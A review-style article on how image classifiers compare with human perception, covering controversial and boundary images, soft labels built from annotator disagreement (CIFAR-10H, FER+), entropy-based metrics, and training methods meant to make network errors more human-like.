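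A second experiment compared seven models that classify small colour photographs with the ratings of 60 people. The model that best predicted those ratings was a hybrid that learned both to classify pictures and to judge how typical they were, ahead of two adversarially trained networks. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than even the best model did.

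### Robust networks against each other

Golan and colleagues' results might suggest that robust networks classify much as people do, and so might the perturbations from adversarially trained networks that change what people report. Reznik and colleagues tested this idea on four of the most robust ImageNet networks, two CNNs and two transformers.

To avoid meaningless patterns, they changed the inputs of BigGAN, a program that had learned to generate pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, instead of changing pixels directly. They adjusted these inputs until one network confidently labelled the picture, say, "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures from eight categories. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each picture received ten answers.

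Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to classify.

The coin-toss figure is not as bad as it sounds, because the average over the four networks had to be about 50%, however human-like they were. On every picture, the two networks being compared gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so exactly one network matched their choice. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people better than the others, but none did. A network that classified these pictures as people do would have scored about 85% and pushed the others below 50%.

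Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the gap. They agreed with people on 67.3% of choices on average, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Robust networks evidently have something in common with people, but their category boundaries are in different places.

### Pictures on the boundary between categories

The same methods can produce pictures that divide people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, supposed that a picture on the boundary between two categories for a network may also be close to one for people. For some pictures, they used two classifiers that had to disagree, as Golan and colleagues had done. For others, they used a single classifier that had to be undecided, for example between 3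 and 7, and minimised

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p(3) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p(7)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The method used a diffusion model to keep the results similar to real handwriting, because earlier attempts without one had produced pictures that people could not read.

After excluding participants who failed on clear digits, Wei and colleagues were left with 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 pictures. For almost 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. Some pairs of digits were much easier to blend than others. More than 35% of the pictures blending 1 and 7, or 4 and 9, divided people between the two digits, compared with less than 3% for 7 and 8.

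"Divided" is a weak criterion here, because each digit needed only 10% of the answers. With about six answers per picture, one differing answer was enough, and it could have been a slip. The analysis also kept people who had misread up to 30% of the clear digits.

The network's uncertainty predicted people's uncertainty poorly, so an image near the network's decision boundary is not necessarily near the human one. Before further training, the entropy of one classifier's probabilities correlated at only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. After the researchers trained it on those answers, the correlation was 0.74. The low initial correlation may partly reflect the choice of pictures, since the researchers had kept only those on which the classifiers were either nearly undecided or very confident.

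In a follow-up, they trained a separate copy of a network for each of 18 people, using that person's answers, and built pictures meant to make two particular people disagree. These pictures made a pair disagree only 3 percentage points more often than earlier pictures did. When a pair did disagree, the two people gave the answers predicted for them, rather than each other's, 12 percentage points more often than with the earlier pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) applies the approach to faces with uncertain emotions, using 1,678 pictures and 66 participants.

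Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, built their pictures with an image generator rather than with the classifiers they tested. The generator turns a description into a list of numbers and makes a picture from that list. They mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions to make 300 pictures, from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. For each observer, they then estimated the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" were equally likely answers.

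People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the scale. Eight ImageNet classifiers switched earlier, and most of them more abruptly. CORnet, the network modelled on the primate brain, was no more human-like than the rest. The scale depends on the generator, so its midpoint is not a correct answer, but people and classifiers saw the same pictures, so the difference between them is real. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the classifiers. They added up the probabilities of all ImageNet categories that counted as ducks or rabbits, which can favour the animal with more categories.

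### Whether artificial images are a fair test

Most of these images are unlike anything a camera will ever take, and the networks were trained only on photographs. So an engineer who wants to sort holiday pictures can reasonably ignore a metamer that looks like static. The tests also show that such images exist, but they don't measure how often a network would be given anything like them.

The objection is weaker if someone proposes the network as a model of human vision. People give some answer to any picture, even if it is "I see nothing", and a model of their vision should predict that answer. Golan and colleagues argue that ordinary images will always be necessary for testing such models but can't be sufficient, because a large enough network can learn to predict people's labels for photographs by a method quite different from theirs. Pictures far from the training distribution show which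 assumptions a model relies on when its training examples no longer help.

A model's score on artificial images is not a general measure of human-likeness, because a different mix of pictures could change which model scores best. About seven in eight of the pictures in Golan and colleagues' experiments were controversial. On the ordinary digits alone, standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model that did best overall. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a standard network trained on ImageNet.

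As with adversarial attacks, the search targets only the network. Nobody can compute a person's metamers, and a person may have blind spots that no one else shares. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their main argument against it is that changes in training and design removed many such blind spots from the networks, so a system can recognise objects with fewer of them. That makes it less likely that people have as many as an ordinary network, but it does not show how many they have.

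## Ambiguous images and disagreement between people

People also disagree about unaltered photographs. If 60 people in 100 call a blurred animal a cat and 40 call it a dog, a human-like classifier should assign a probability of about 60% to cat and 40% to dog. Most datasets record only one label per image, so to test this, researchers have to collect labels from many people for each image. They also have to work out whether people disagreed because the image was ambiguous or because some of them weren't paying attention.

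### Four reasons why labels differ

Two people may label the same image differently for at least four reasons.

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture has two readings | A drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit | Nothing, because both readings fit |
| The picture contains too little information | A brown animal only 12 pixels wide | A sharper photograph |
| The categories overlap | A breakwater on a seashore | Allowing both labels |
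| Someone was careless | A clear photograph of a cat with the label "dog" | Asking again |

All of these images are ambiguous except the clear photograph of a cat.

A hard label hides these differences. Suppose a dataset records "duck", "dog", "breakwater" and "dog" for the four examples. A network would learn all four labels in the same way, although only the last one is a plain mistake. A soft label records how people's answers split but not why. A 60/40 split could come from two readings of the image, a lack of detail or overlapping categories.

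More detailed questions can reveal some of the reasons people disagree. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. People who think a shape is equally good as a 4 and a 9 can say "yes" to both, while those who can't make it out can say "unsure". For one image, people gave different answers although nobody was unsure, which the researchers attribute to careless annotators. For another, four of the six people were unsure.

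The recorded label can also be correct about what the writer intended but wrong about what most people see. For example, an image may be labeled "7" because the writer meant to write a 7, even though most readers see a 1.

### Entropy and cross-entropy

Entropy measures how divided people are about an image. If a share $p_k$ of them chose category $k$, the entropy of their answers is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

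The entropy of people's answers is 0 if everybody agrees and highest if the answers are spread equally over all categories. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A 98/2 split has an entropy of 0.10 nats, and a 60/40 split has 0.67 nats.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities $q_k$ predict those answers:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

With a hard label, the formula reduces to the usual training loss, −ln *q* for the recorded category.

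Suppose that 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, and that the dataset records "cat". Three models give the following probabilities:

| Model | Cat | Dog | Counts as correct | Loss with the hard label | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0.80 | 0.72 |

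Models A and B are equally accurate on this image, and training on the hard label would favour A. But A gives a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that 40% of people chose, so its cross-entropy with their answers is almost three times as high as B's. Model C gets the image wrong but still predicts people's answers much better than A does.

B's cross-entropy is the lowest possible for this image, because it equals the entropy of the answers themselves. Anything above that is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's:

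$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

For A, the 1.85 nats consist of 0.67 for people's disagreement and 1.18 for the model's failure to predict it.

Matching people's entropy is a weaker test than matching their answers. If 60% of people answer "cat" and 40% answer "dog", a model that gives "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.60 has the same entropy, and so does one that gives "cat" 0.60 and "truck" 0.40.

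### Collecting 51 answers for every picture

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the best-known set of such answers for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 human answers to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes some of them hard to identify. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects that a few dozen answers per image would show little disagreement.

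The 2,571 participants each classified 200 images online by clicking on one of ten labels around the picture, as quickly and accurately as possible but without a time limit. The positions of the labels varied between participants. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50. After every 20 images, participants saw an obvious one as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right, so a participant could misclassify two of the ten and stay in the dataset.

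### Training on people's answers

Peterson and colleagues trained eight CNN designs on these images, once with the recorded hard labels and once with soft labels based on people's answers. They then tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar pictures, from other CIFAR-10 images to images from ImageNet categories only loosely related to those in CIFAR-10, where a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer.

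Soft labels improved every network's accuracy on every test set. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar images. The researchers conclude that human labels help more as images become less like the training set, which is true if the gain is measured in percentage points. But soft labels removed no larger a share of the errors on the least familiar images (about 4%) than on CIFAR-10 (about 6%).

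Cross-entropy with the recorded labels fell much more, by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on the least familiar images. Most of this improvement probably came from lower confidence in wrong answers. If a network misclassifies a zebra labelled "horse" but raises the probability of "horse" from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0 even though its answer stays the same. Networks trained with soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choices were also about 5% better.

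These gains might have come from any labels that spread probability over several categories. To test this, the researchers trained the networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then continued training on the test images with different kinds of labels. One alternative gave every cat picture the same soft label, the average of people's answers to all the cats, and did the same for the other categories. Another was mixup, which blends two pictures and their hard labels in the same proportion. A third labeled each image with one human answer, drawn at random in every round of training.

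The table gives cross-entropies averaged over the eight networks. The last column covers 2,000 new pictures that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Labels in the last stage of training | People's answers to unseen images | Recorded labels of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| One soft label per category | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| One soft label per image | 0.31 | 0.39 |
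| One human answer drawn at random | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Networks trained on people's answers to individual images were clearly the best at predicting people's answers to unseen images. On average, they did equally well whether they learned from soft labels or from one randomly drawn answer at a time. No model could have reduced the average cross-entropy to zero, because people disagree. The minimum is the average entropy of people's answers, which is about 0.17 nats when converted from the figure Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* Compared with hard labels, training on people's answers to each image therefore removed about 60% of the cross-entropy above this minimum.

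For the new images with recorded labels, people's answers to individual pictures mattered much less. One average soft label per category did almost as well as 10,000 separate ones. Mixup, which needs no human answers beyond the hard labels, did only slightly worse overall, and it did better than separate soft labels for two of the eight networks.

### Soft labels under attack

The title of the 2019 paper is partly a claim about adversarial perturbations. Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks with the one-step method, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Average accuracy under attack across the eight designs was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with soft labels. Accuracy was higher with soft labels for five designs, lower for two and the same for one. Average cross-entropy fell from 5.7 with hard labels to 2.8 with soft labels.

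A repeated attack lowered accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels, so soft labels did not make the networks robust in the sense of keeping the right answer. The loss rose more slowly with soft labels, and the researchers describe these networks as needing more effort to attack. The soft-label networks were also less confident in their wrong answers, which is useful if someone monitors their confidence. Networks with adversarial training get far more images right, even against larger perturbations.

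### Better labels or softer labels

The hard labels in Peterson and colleagues' comparison were CIFAR-10's original labels, some of which may be wrong. Collecting fifty new answers per image can correct these errors as well as measure disagreement. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues trained networks in three ways: with the original labels, with the new majority answer as a hard label, and with soft labels based on all the new answers.

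The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and synthetic digits that a program made by blending two digits. The synthetic digits had labels based on another network's probabilities. People's majority answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

The table shows results for LeNet, a small CNN, on the images that divided people. Accuracy here means agreement with people's majority answer, and a KL divergence of 0 would mean the network matched people's answers exactly.

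| Training labels | Handwritten: accuracy | Handwritten: KL | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| People's majority answer | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| People's soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels had no effect on accuracy for the handwritten digits, where few labels had changed, but provided half of the gain for the synthetic digits. Soft labels added 3 to 4 points on both. They affected the KL divergence much more, because even a correct hard label doesn't show how many people saw something else.

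The network-made labels were a poor substitute for human ones. On the synthetic digits that divided people, LeNet learned to reproduce these labels with 88% accuracy but matched people's majority answer on only 56% of the digits. A benchmark that used the network-made labels would have ranked this network far above those trained on human answers. Pavlovic and colleagues also correlated a network's confidence with the share of people who were unsure. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels, −0.38 when trained on majority answers and −0.10 when trained on the network-made labels.

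This result applies to one way of generating labels. Peterson and colleagues had more success when they averaged the predictions of their eight networks before any training on human answers. The average had a cross-entropy of 0.41 with people's answers, which was better than any single network achieved with hard labels alone but worse than every network trained on separate soft labels.

### When cheaper labels are good enough

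Label smoothing is even cheaper. It gives the recorded category a probability such as 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the others, so an image labelled "cat" gets the same probability for "truck" as for "dog". *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises earlier studies of soft labels for not testing different strengths of label smoothing. If some strength worked as well as human answers, there would be little reason to pay for dozens of answers per image.

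Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, include one label-smoothing result in a comparison on CIFAR-10H. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000. Their hard labels were people's majority answers, so the advantage of soft labels cannot come from correcting wrong labels. The last column shows the correlation between the entropy of the network's probabilities and the entropy of people's answers.

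| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy with people's answers | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 85.7% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| One human answer drawn per round | 87.0% | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Mixup gave the highest accuracy, so human answers are not necessary for high accuracy. It also came close to human soft labels in cross-entropy. But label smoothing and mixup both lowered the entropy correlation compared with training on the majority answer. They made the network less confident in general without teaching it which images people find ambiguous.

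Training on one human answer drawn at random in each round worked as well as training on the full soft label, as it had for Peterson and colleagues. If an image is labelled "cat" in 60% of rounds and "dog" in 40%, its average target over many rounds is the same as a fixed 60/40 label. A developer can therefore use people's answers without changing the loss function.

Not every image needs 50 answers. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew only five answers per image, soft labels achieved a cross-entropy of 0.59, about two thirds of the way from the score for majority answers to the score for the full soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues collected only about six answers per digit.

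Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, focused on harder images. They chose 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H so that strong disagreement was well represented, and trained a small classifier on features from a frozen DINOv2 model. Accuracy was about 78% with hard or soft labels, but soft labels reduced the KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.41 and raised the entropy correlation from 0.35 to 0.49.

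They argue that when people legitimately disagree, their answers are the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one true label. This is convincing for the drawing of a duck or rabbit, where no further fact would decide between the answers. It is less convincing for a tiny picture of an animal that was either a cat or a dog. A 60/40 split is a good summary of what people can tell from that picture, but an engineer may want a model that identifies the animal more reliably. Where people were careless, their answers are a noisy estimate. A test of human-like classification aims to predict what people will answer, so the split is the right target for both the drawing and the tiny picture, but not for careless answers.

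### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

Most classifiers in use learn from hard labels. Singh and Pakrashi tested whether such models are nevertheless less certain about images that people disagree about. They took eight networks pretrained on other images, from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3), and trained them further with hard labels.

They tested the networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. Between three and ten people had labelled each face with one of eight expressions, such as fear, surprise or contempt. For each image, they compared the entropy of people's answers with that of a network's probabilities. They also checked whether all eight networks chose the same label.

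| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 3,572 |
| People per image | about 51 | at most 10 |
| People unanimous | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Networks unanimous | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| Networks unanimous, people divided | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Entropy correlation, single networks | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Entropy correlation, average of eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Singh and Pakrashi highlight the fifth row. They write that for half of the CIFAR-10H images and a third of the faces, people saw more than one valid label while the networks settled on one. They call this a critical failure because people would want an expert to look at these images, but a system that relied on agreement between networks would label them without expert review.

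### One stray click in 51

The 50.4% for CIFAR-10H depends heavily on the number of people. An image counts as divided if a single person out of about 51 chose another label, whereas only eight networks have to agree. Suppose that every image is perfectly clear but that each person clicks on the wrong label 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 51 people agree is then

$$0.99^{51} \approx 0.60$$

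so about 40% of perfectly clear images would count as divided. With eight people, the figure would be only 8%. It makes no difference whether everybody slips once in a hundred images or a few careless people slip far more often, as long as people are assigned to images at random.

If each person slipped on 2% of clear images, all 51 people would agree on 36% of them, which is the share on which people were actually unanimous. Eight people with the same slip rate would all agree on 85%, slightly more than the eight networks did. A gap as large as the one in the table could therefore arise even if none of the images were ambiguous.

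Random slips do not explain all the disagreement in CIFAR-10H, because when people disagreed, their second most common answer tended to be a related category, such as "horse" for a deer. But most of the disagreement was slight. Singh and Pakrashi divide each image's entropy by its maximum possible value, and the average for CIFAR-10H is 0.075 on this scale. Most of the images with any disagreement were well below that average. With 51 answers for an image, this means one person, or at most two, disagreed with the rest.

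The networks' unanimous answers were also nearly always right, with eight errors on the 5,044 images where the networks agreed and people did not. The rest are hard to call critical failures when one or two people in 51 chose another label and the networks chose the correct one.

A fairer comparison would draw eight people at random for each image and count how often all eight agree. If one person in 51 dissented, the eight would still be unanimous 84% of the time. The published answers would be enough to run this test on the whole dataset.

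The figure for FER+ is more reliable, because at most ten people labelled each face. If each person mislabelled 1% of images by accident, ten people would disagree on about 10% of clear images, but people disagreed on 72% of the faces. Accidents alone would cause that much disagreement only if each person made them about 12% of the time. The average entropy was 0.247, roughly what two dissenting votes in ten would produce. The networks were also wrong more often, on 103 of the 1,195 faces where they agreed and people did not.

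### What the correlations add

The entropy correlations show that the networks' uncertainty is related to people's, but not closely. Because these correlations use the whole range of entropies, they do not depend on whether a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. The networks also disagreed with each other more often on images that divided people. On CIFAR-10H, they disagreed on 22% of those images and 7% of the rest, and on FER+ they disagreed on 54% and 19%. Disagreement between networks is therefore a useful sign that people may disagree too, but people may also disagree when the networks are unanimous.

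Careless answers can lower the correlations, however, because Singh and Pakrashi used rank correlations, which depend on the order of the images. An easy picture may receive 51 votes for "ship" rather than 50 purely by chance, and no model can predict the resulting change in rank. Researchers could estimate a ceiling for the correlations by computing each image's entropy separately from two halves of the voters and correlating the results. This would show how much chance matters, but Singh and Pakrashi report no such figure.

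The results of Gheibi and Ghazizadeh suggest that the highest achievable correlation may be well below 1. Their network learned directly from people's answers, yet its rank correlation with the entropy of people's answers on unseen images was only 0.39. It had far fewer training images than Singh and Pakrashi's networks, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Still, a correlation of 0.36 looks less poor if training on people's answers achieves only slightly more.

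Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the correlations were higher on FER+ because its training labels were majority votes, while those of CIFAR-10 were not. Another possible reason is that people disagree much more about faces, so the entropies vary more widely and a few careless votes change the order of the images less. The study did not vary the source of the labels separately from the type of image, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

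Confidence thresholds are a more practical test, because many systems act on their own when a model is confident and refer the other images to a person. On CIFAR-10H, the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on 84% of images. People's average entropy on these was 0.057, between the values for one and two dissenting votes in 51, so the networks can safely handle most of these images alone. On FER+, confidence exceeded 0.95 on 49% of the faces, and people's average entropy on these was 0.156, about the same as for one dissenting vote in ten. A threshold therefore filters out much of the disagreement about faces, but far from all of it.

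All eight networks are fairly small and learned from hard labels, so the study says little about the large VLMs of 2026.

### Ambiguous objects in whole scenes

Each CIFAR-10 picture shows one object. In a photograph of a street or kitchen, people can also disagree about whether a small or half-hidden object is there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) collected soft labels for such scenes, using four standard datasets for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and naming it. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain mostly everyday scenes.

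Annotators first marked everything that might belong to a category. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its category or answered "can't solve". Ambiguous objects received another 11 answers. The new labels cover 40% more objects than the original labels in COCO and 60% more in KITTI, mainly because the original annotators left out small, hidden or crowded objects.

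The form of the question changed people's answers. In the standard version, annotators saw a suggested category, and unsure people tend to accept a suggestion. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested category's share of answers was 16.8 percentage points higher than when other people labelled the same objects without a suggestion. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 7.2 points. There was no such bias in KITTI. A different question might therefore have produced a different soft label.

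Penquitt and colleagues compared these labels with the probabilities of six detectors. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The distance between people's probabilities and a model's is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. For example, if people split 60/40 between two categories and a model splits 99/1, the distance is 0.39. For objects in COCO that the detectors had located correctly, the average distance ranged from 0.25 for Faster R-CNN, an older design, to 0.75 for OWL-ViT, which finds objects from a description in words. Grounding DINO, which also takes descriptions, was the most accurate detector on COCO by the usual measure, but its average distance was 0.38. Across all models and datasets, detection accuracy had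 practically no correlation with this distance (−0.02).

On another measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, the detectors' answers were between 0.26 and 0.63 from people's on correctly located objects, compared with about 0.1 between two groups of people. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers converted the detectors' scores into probabilities. Several detectors score each category separately, so their scores need not add up to 1, and the researchers had to construct a probability that the box contained no object. Faster R-CNN, the only detector that computes this probability itself, was the closest to people. A detector can therefore be far from people's answers because it assigns substantial probability to "no object", even if it divides the rest between "cup" and "bowl" just as they do.

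## Which changes in training make models fail more like people

Soft-label training uses people's answers as the training target, which brings a network's probabilities closer to theirs. Researchers have also tried less direct changes, such as teaching a network which parts of a picture people find useful, or starting its training with blurred pictures because infants see poorly. Many report that their networks became more human-like, but they use different tests, and few report error consistency with people.

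### Training on the image regions people use

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game called ClickMe. Players select the parts of an ImageNet photograph that they think identify the object, and a network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. Pixels that players select more often count as more important. The game produced maps of important regions for 196,499 photographs. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools.

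The researchers made a comparable map for each network by computing the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, which shows where a small change would affect the answer most. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. The best of 84 existing networks reached 38% of the human level. Half did no better than the average of all the human maps, which mainly marks the centre of the picture.

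Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a second term to the usual loss that grows with the distance between the network's map and the human map, measured at several levels of detail. The method raised a ViT's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%.

The score is calculated on new photographs but uses the same kind of map that the network was trained to imitate, so a network might learn to produce human-like gradients without classifying any differently. Fel and colleagues' experiment with 199 people makes this less likely. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although its training had not included this task. However, the experiment compared average accuracies, not answers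 to individual pictures.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that harmonized networks also predicted recordings from monkeys' brains better, and that their sensitivity to adversarial perturbations became more human-like.

### Training on similarity judgements

A network may treat a lizard as similar to a plant because both are green and have a similar texture, while people group the lizard with other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They used an odd-one-out task with three pictures per trial.

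Human answers are too expensive to collect for millions of picture sets, so the researchers adjusted one large network to predict an existing collection of human choices. It predicted 61.7% of the choices in new trials, where disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%. The researchers then used this teacher network to estimate how likely people would be to pick each picture in new sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks further on these estimates.

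In a test against new human judgements on sets of pictures from broadly different categories, the original networks matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After the extra training, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time. This is higher than the 62% agreement between people, which is possible because a majority choice is less noisy than one person's answer. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times on these sets also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

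The gains were smaller when all three pictures came from the same category. When two pictures shared a category and the third did not, some networks had already matched people about as well as the noise in human answers allows.

The extra training also made the networks more robust, as their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Neither this test nor the odd-one-out task shows whether the networks mislabel the same photographs as people.

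### Training on noisy and blurred images

Training on degraded images can make a network rely less on fine texture. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise. They tested it on the 17 sets of altered images from the model-vs-human benchmark, with and without further noise.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
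|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Training with noise nearly tripled the shape bias but hardly changed error consistency. Also adding noise to the test images raised the shape bias further, but error consistency fell below the ordinary network's. Part of this fall may come from the wider accuracy gap, since people classify about 72% of these images correctly.

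Training on blurred images has had a similarly small effect on errors. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jang and Tong had earlier found slightly higher error consistency in blur-trained networks than in standard ones, but the values stayed well below 0.2.

### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the degradation gradually during training. They combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule with three parts:

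- **Sharpness.** Early pictures are blurred. For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur width of about 9 pixels and normal 20/20 vision to 0.3 pixels.
- **Contrast.** The program splits each picture into wave patterns and deletes those that are too weak for a viewer of the simulated age to see. Fewer patterns disappear as the simulated viewer gets older.
- **Colour.** Pictures start out grey and slowly gain colour.

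In the "balanced" version, each pass through the training images stands for two months of life. All tests used sharp, full-colour pictures unless the test involved distorting them.

On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The developmental diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0% in a version tuned for accuracy. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. A third version, tuned for shape, reached a shape bias of 90%, close to the adult average of 96%.

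Blur, the focus of earlier studies, contributed little. When the researchers applied each part of the schedule separately to a smaller collection of images, blur gave a shape bias of 41% and contrast gave 73%, compared with 34% for ordinary training and 85% for all three parts together. A network that received the same degradations in random order ended with a lower shape bias, so the gain does not come only from seeing varied degraded images.

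Lu and colleagues also tested how well models recognize shape, in addition to how strongly they prefer it, using pictures in which the elements of a scene form a larger shape. The shape-tuned network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of these pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a VLM, named it in 21.2%, even with instructions to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias.

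The diet also improved robustness. With severe noise, blur or weather effects, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one. Its accuracy on increasingly blurred pictures roughly followed that of 20 people. The blur result is partly expected because the network had trained on blurred pictures, but the gains on noise and snow are harder to explain that way. Under one repeated adversarial attack, the diet raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. Adversarially trained networks did well against such attacks but worse than the diet-trained network on many ordinary distortions.

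Lu and colleagues do not claim that their pictures show what infants see. Their main experiments compare networks with people by shape bias and average accuracy, so they do not show whether this training makes networks fail on the same images as people. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) uses a related schedule for colour and sharpness and adds short sequences of smoothly changing views. Its networks learned from unlabelled videos and also became more robust to distortions.

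### Classifiers made from image generators

A program that generates pictures from text can also classify them. Jaini and colleagues did this with two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They add noise to a test picture $x$ and have the model reconstruct it once for each category, using a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category $y$ whose reconstruction $\tilde{x}_y$ is closest to the original, averaged over different amounts of noise $t$:

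$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_y \rVert^2\,\big]$$

The weight $w_t$ determines how much each noise level counts. If the average error is 0.20 with the description of a dog and 0.26 with the description of a clock, the model classifies the picture as a dog. A third generator, Parti, directly calculates the probability of the picture given each description.

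The table compares these generators with people and ordinary classifiers on the same benchmark. The human figures are those that Wolff and colleagues give.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
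| CLIP, one description per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |

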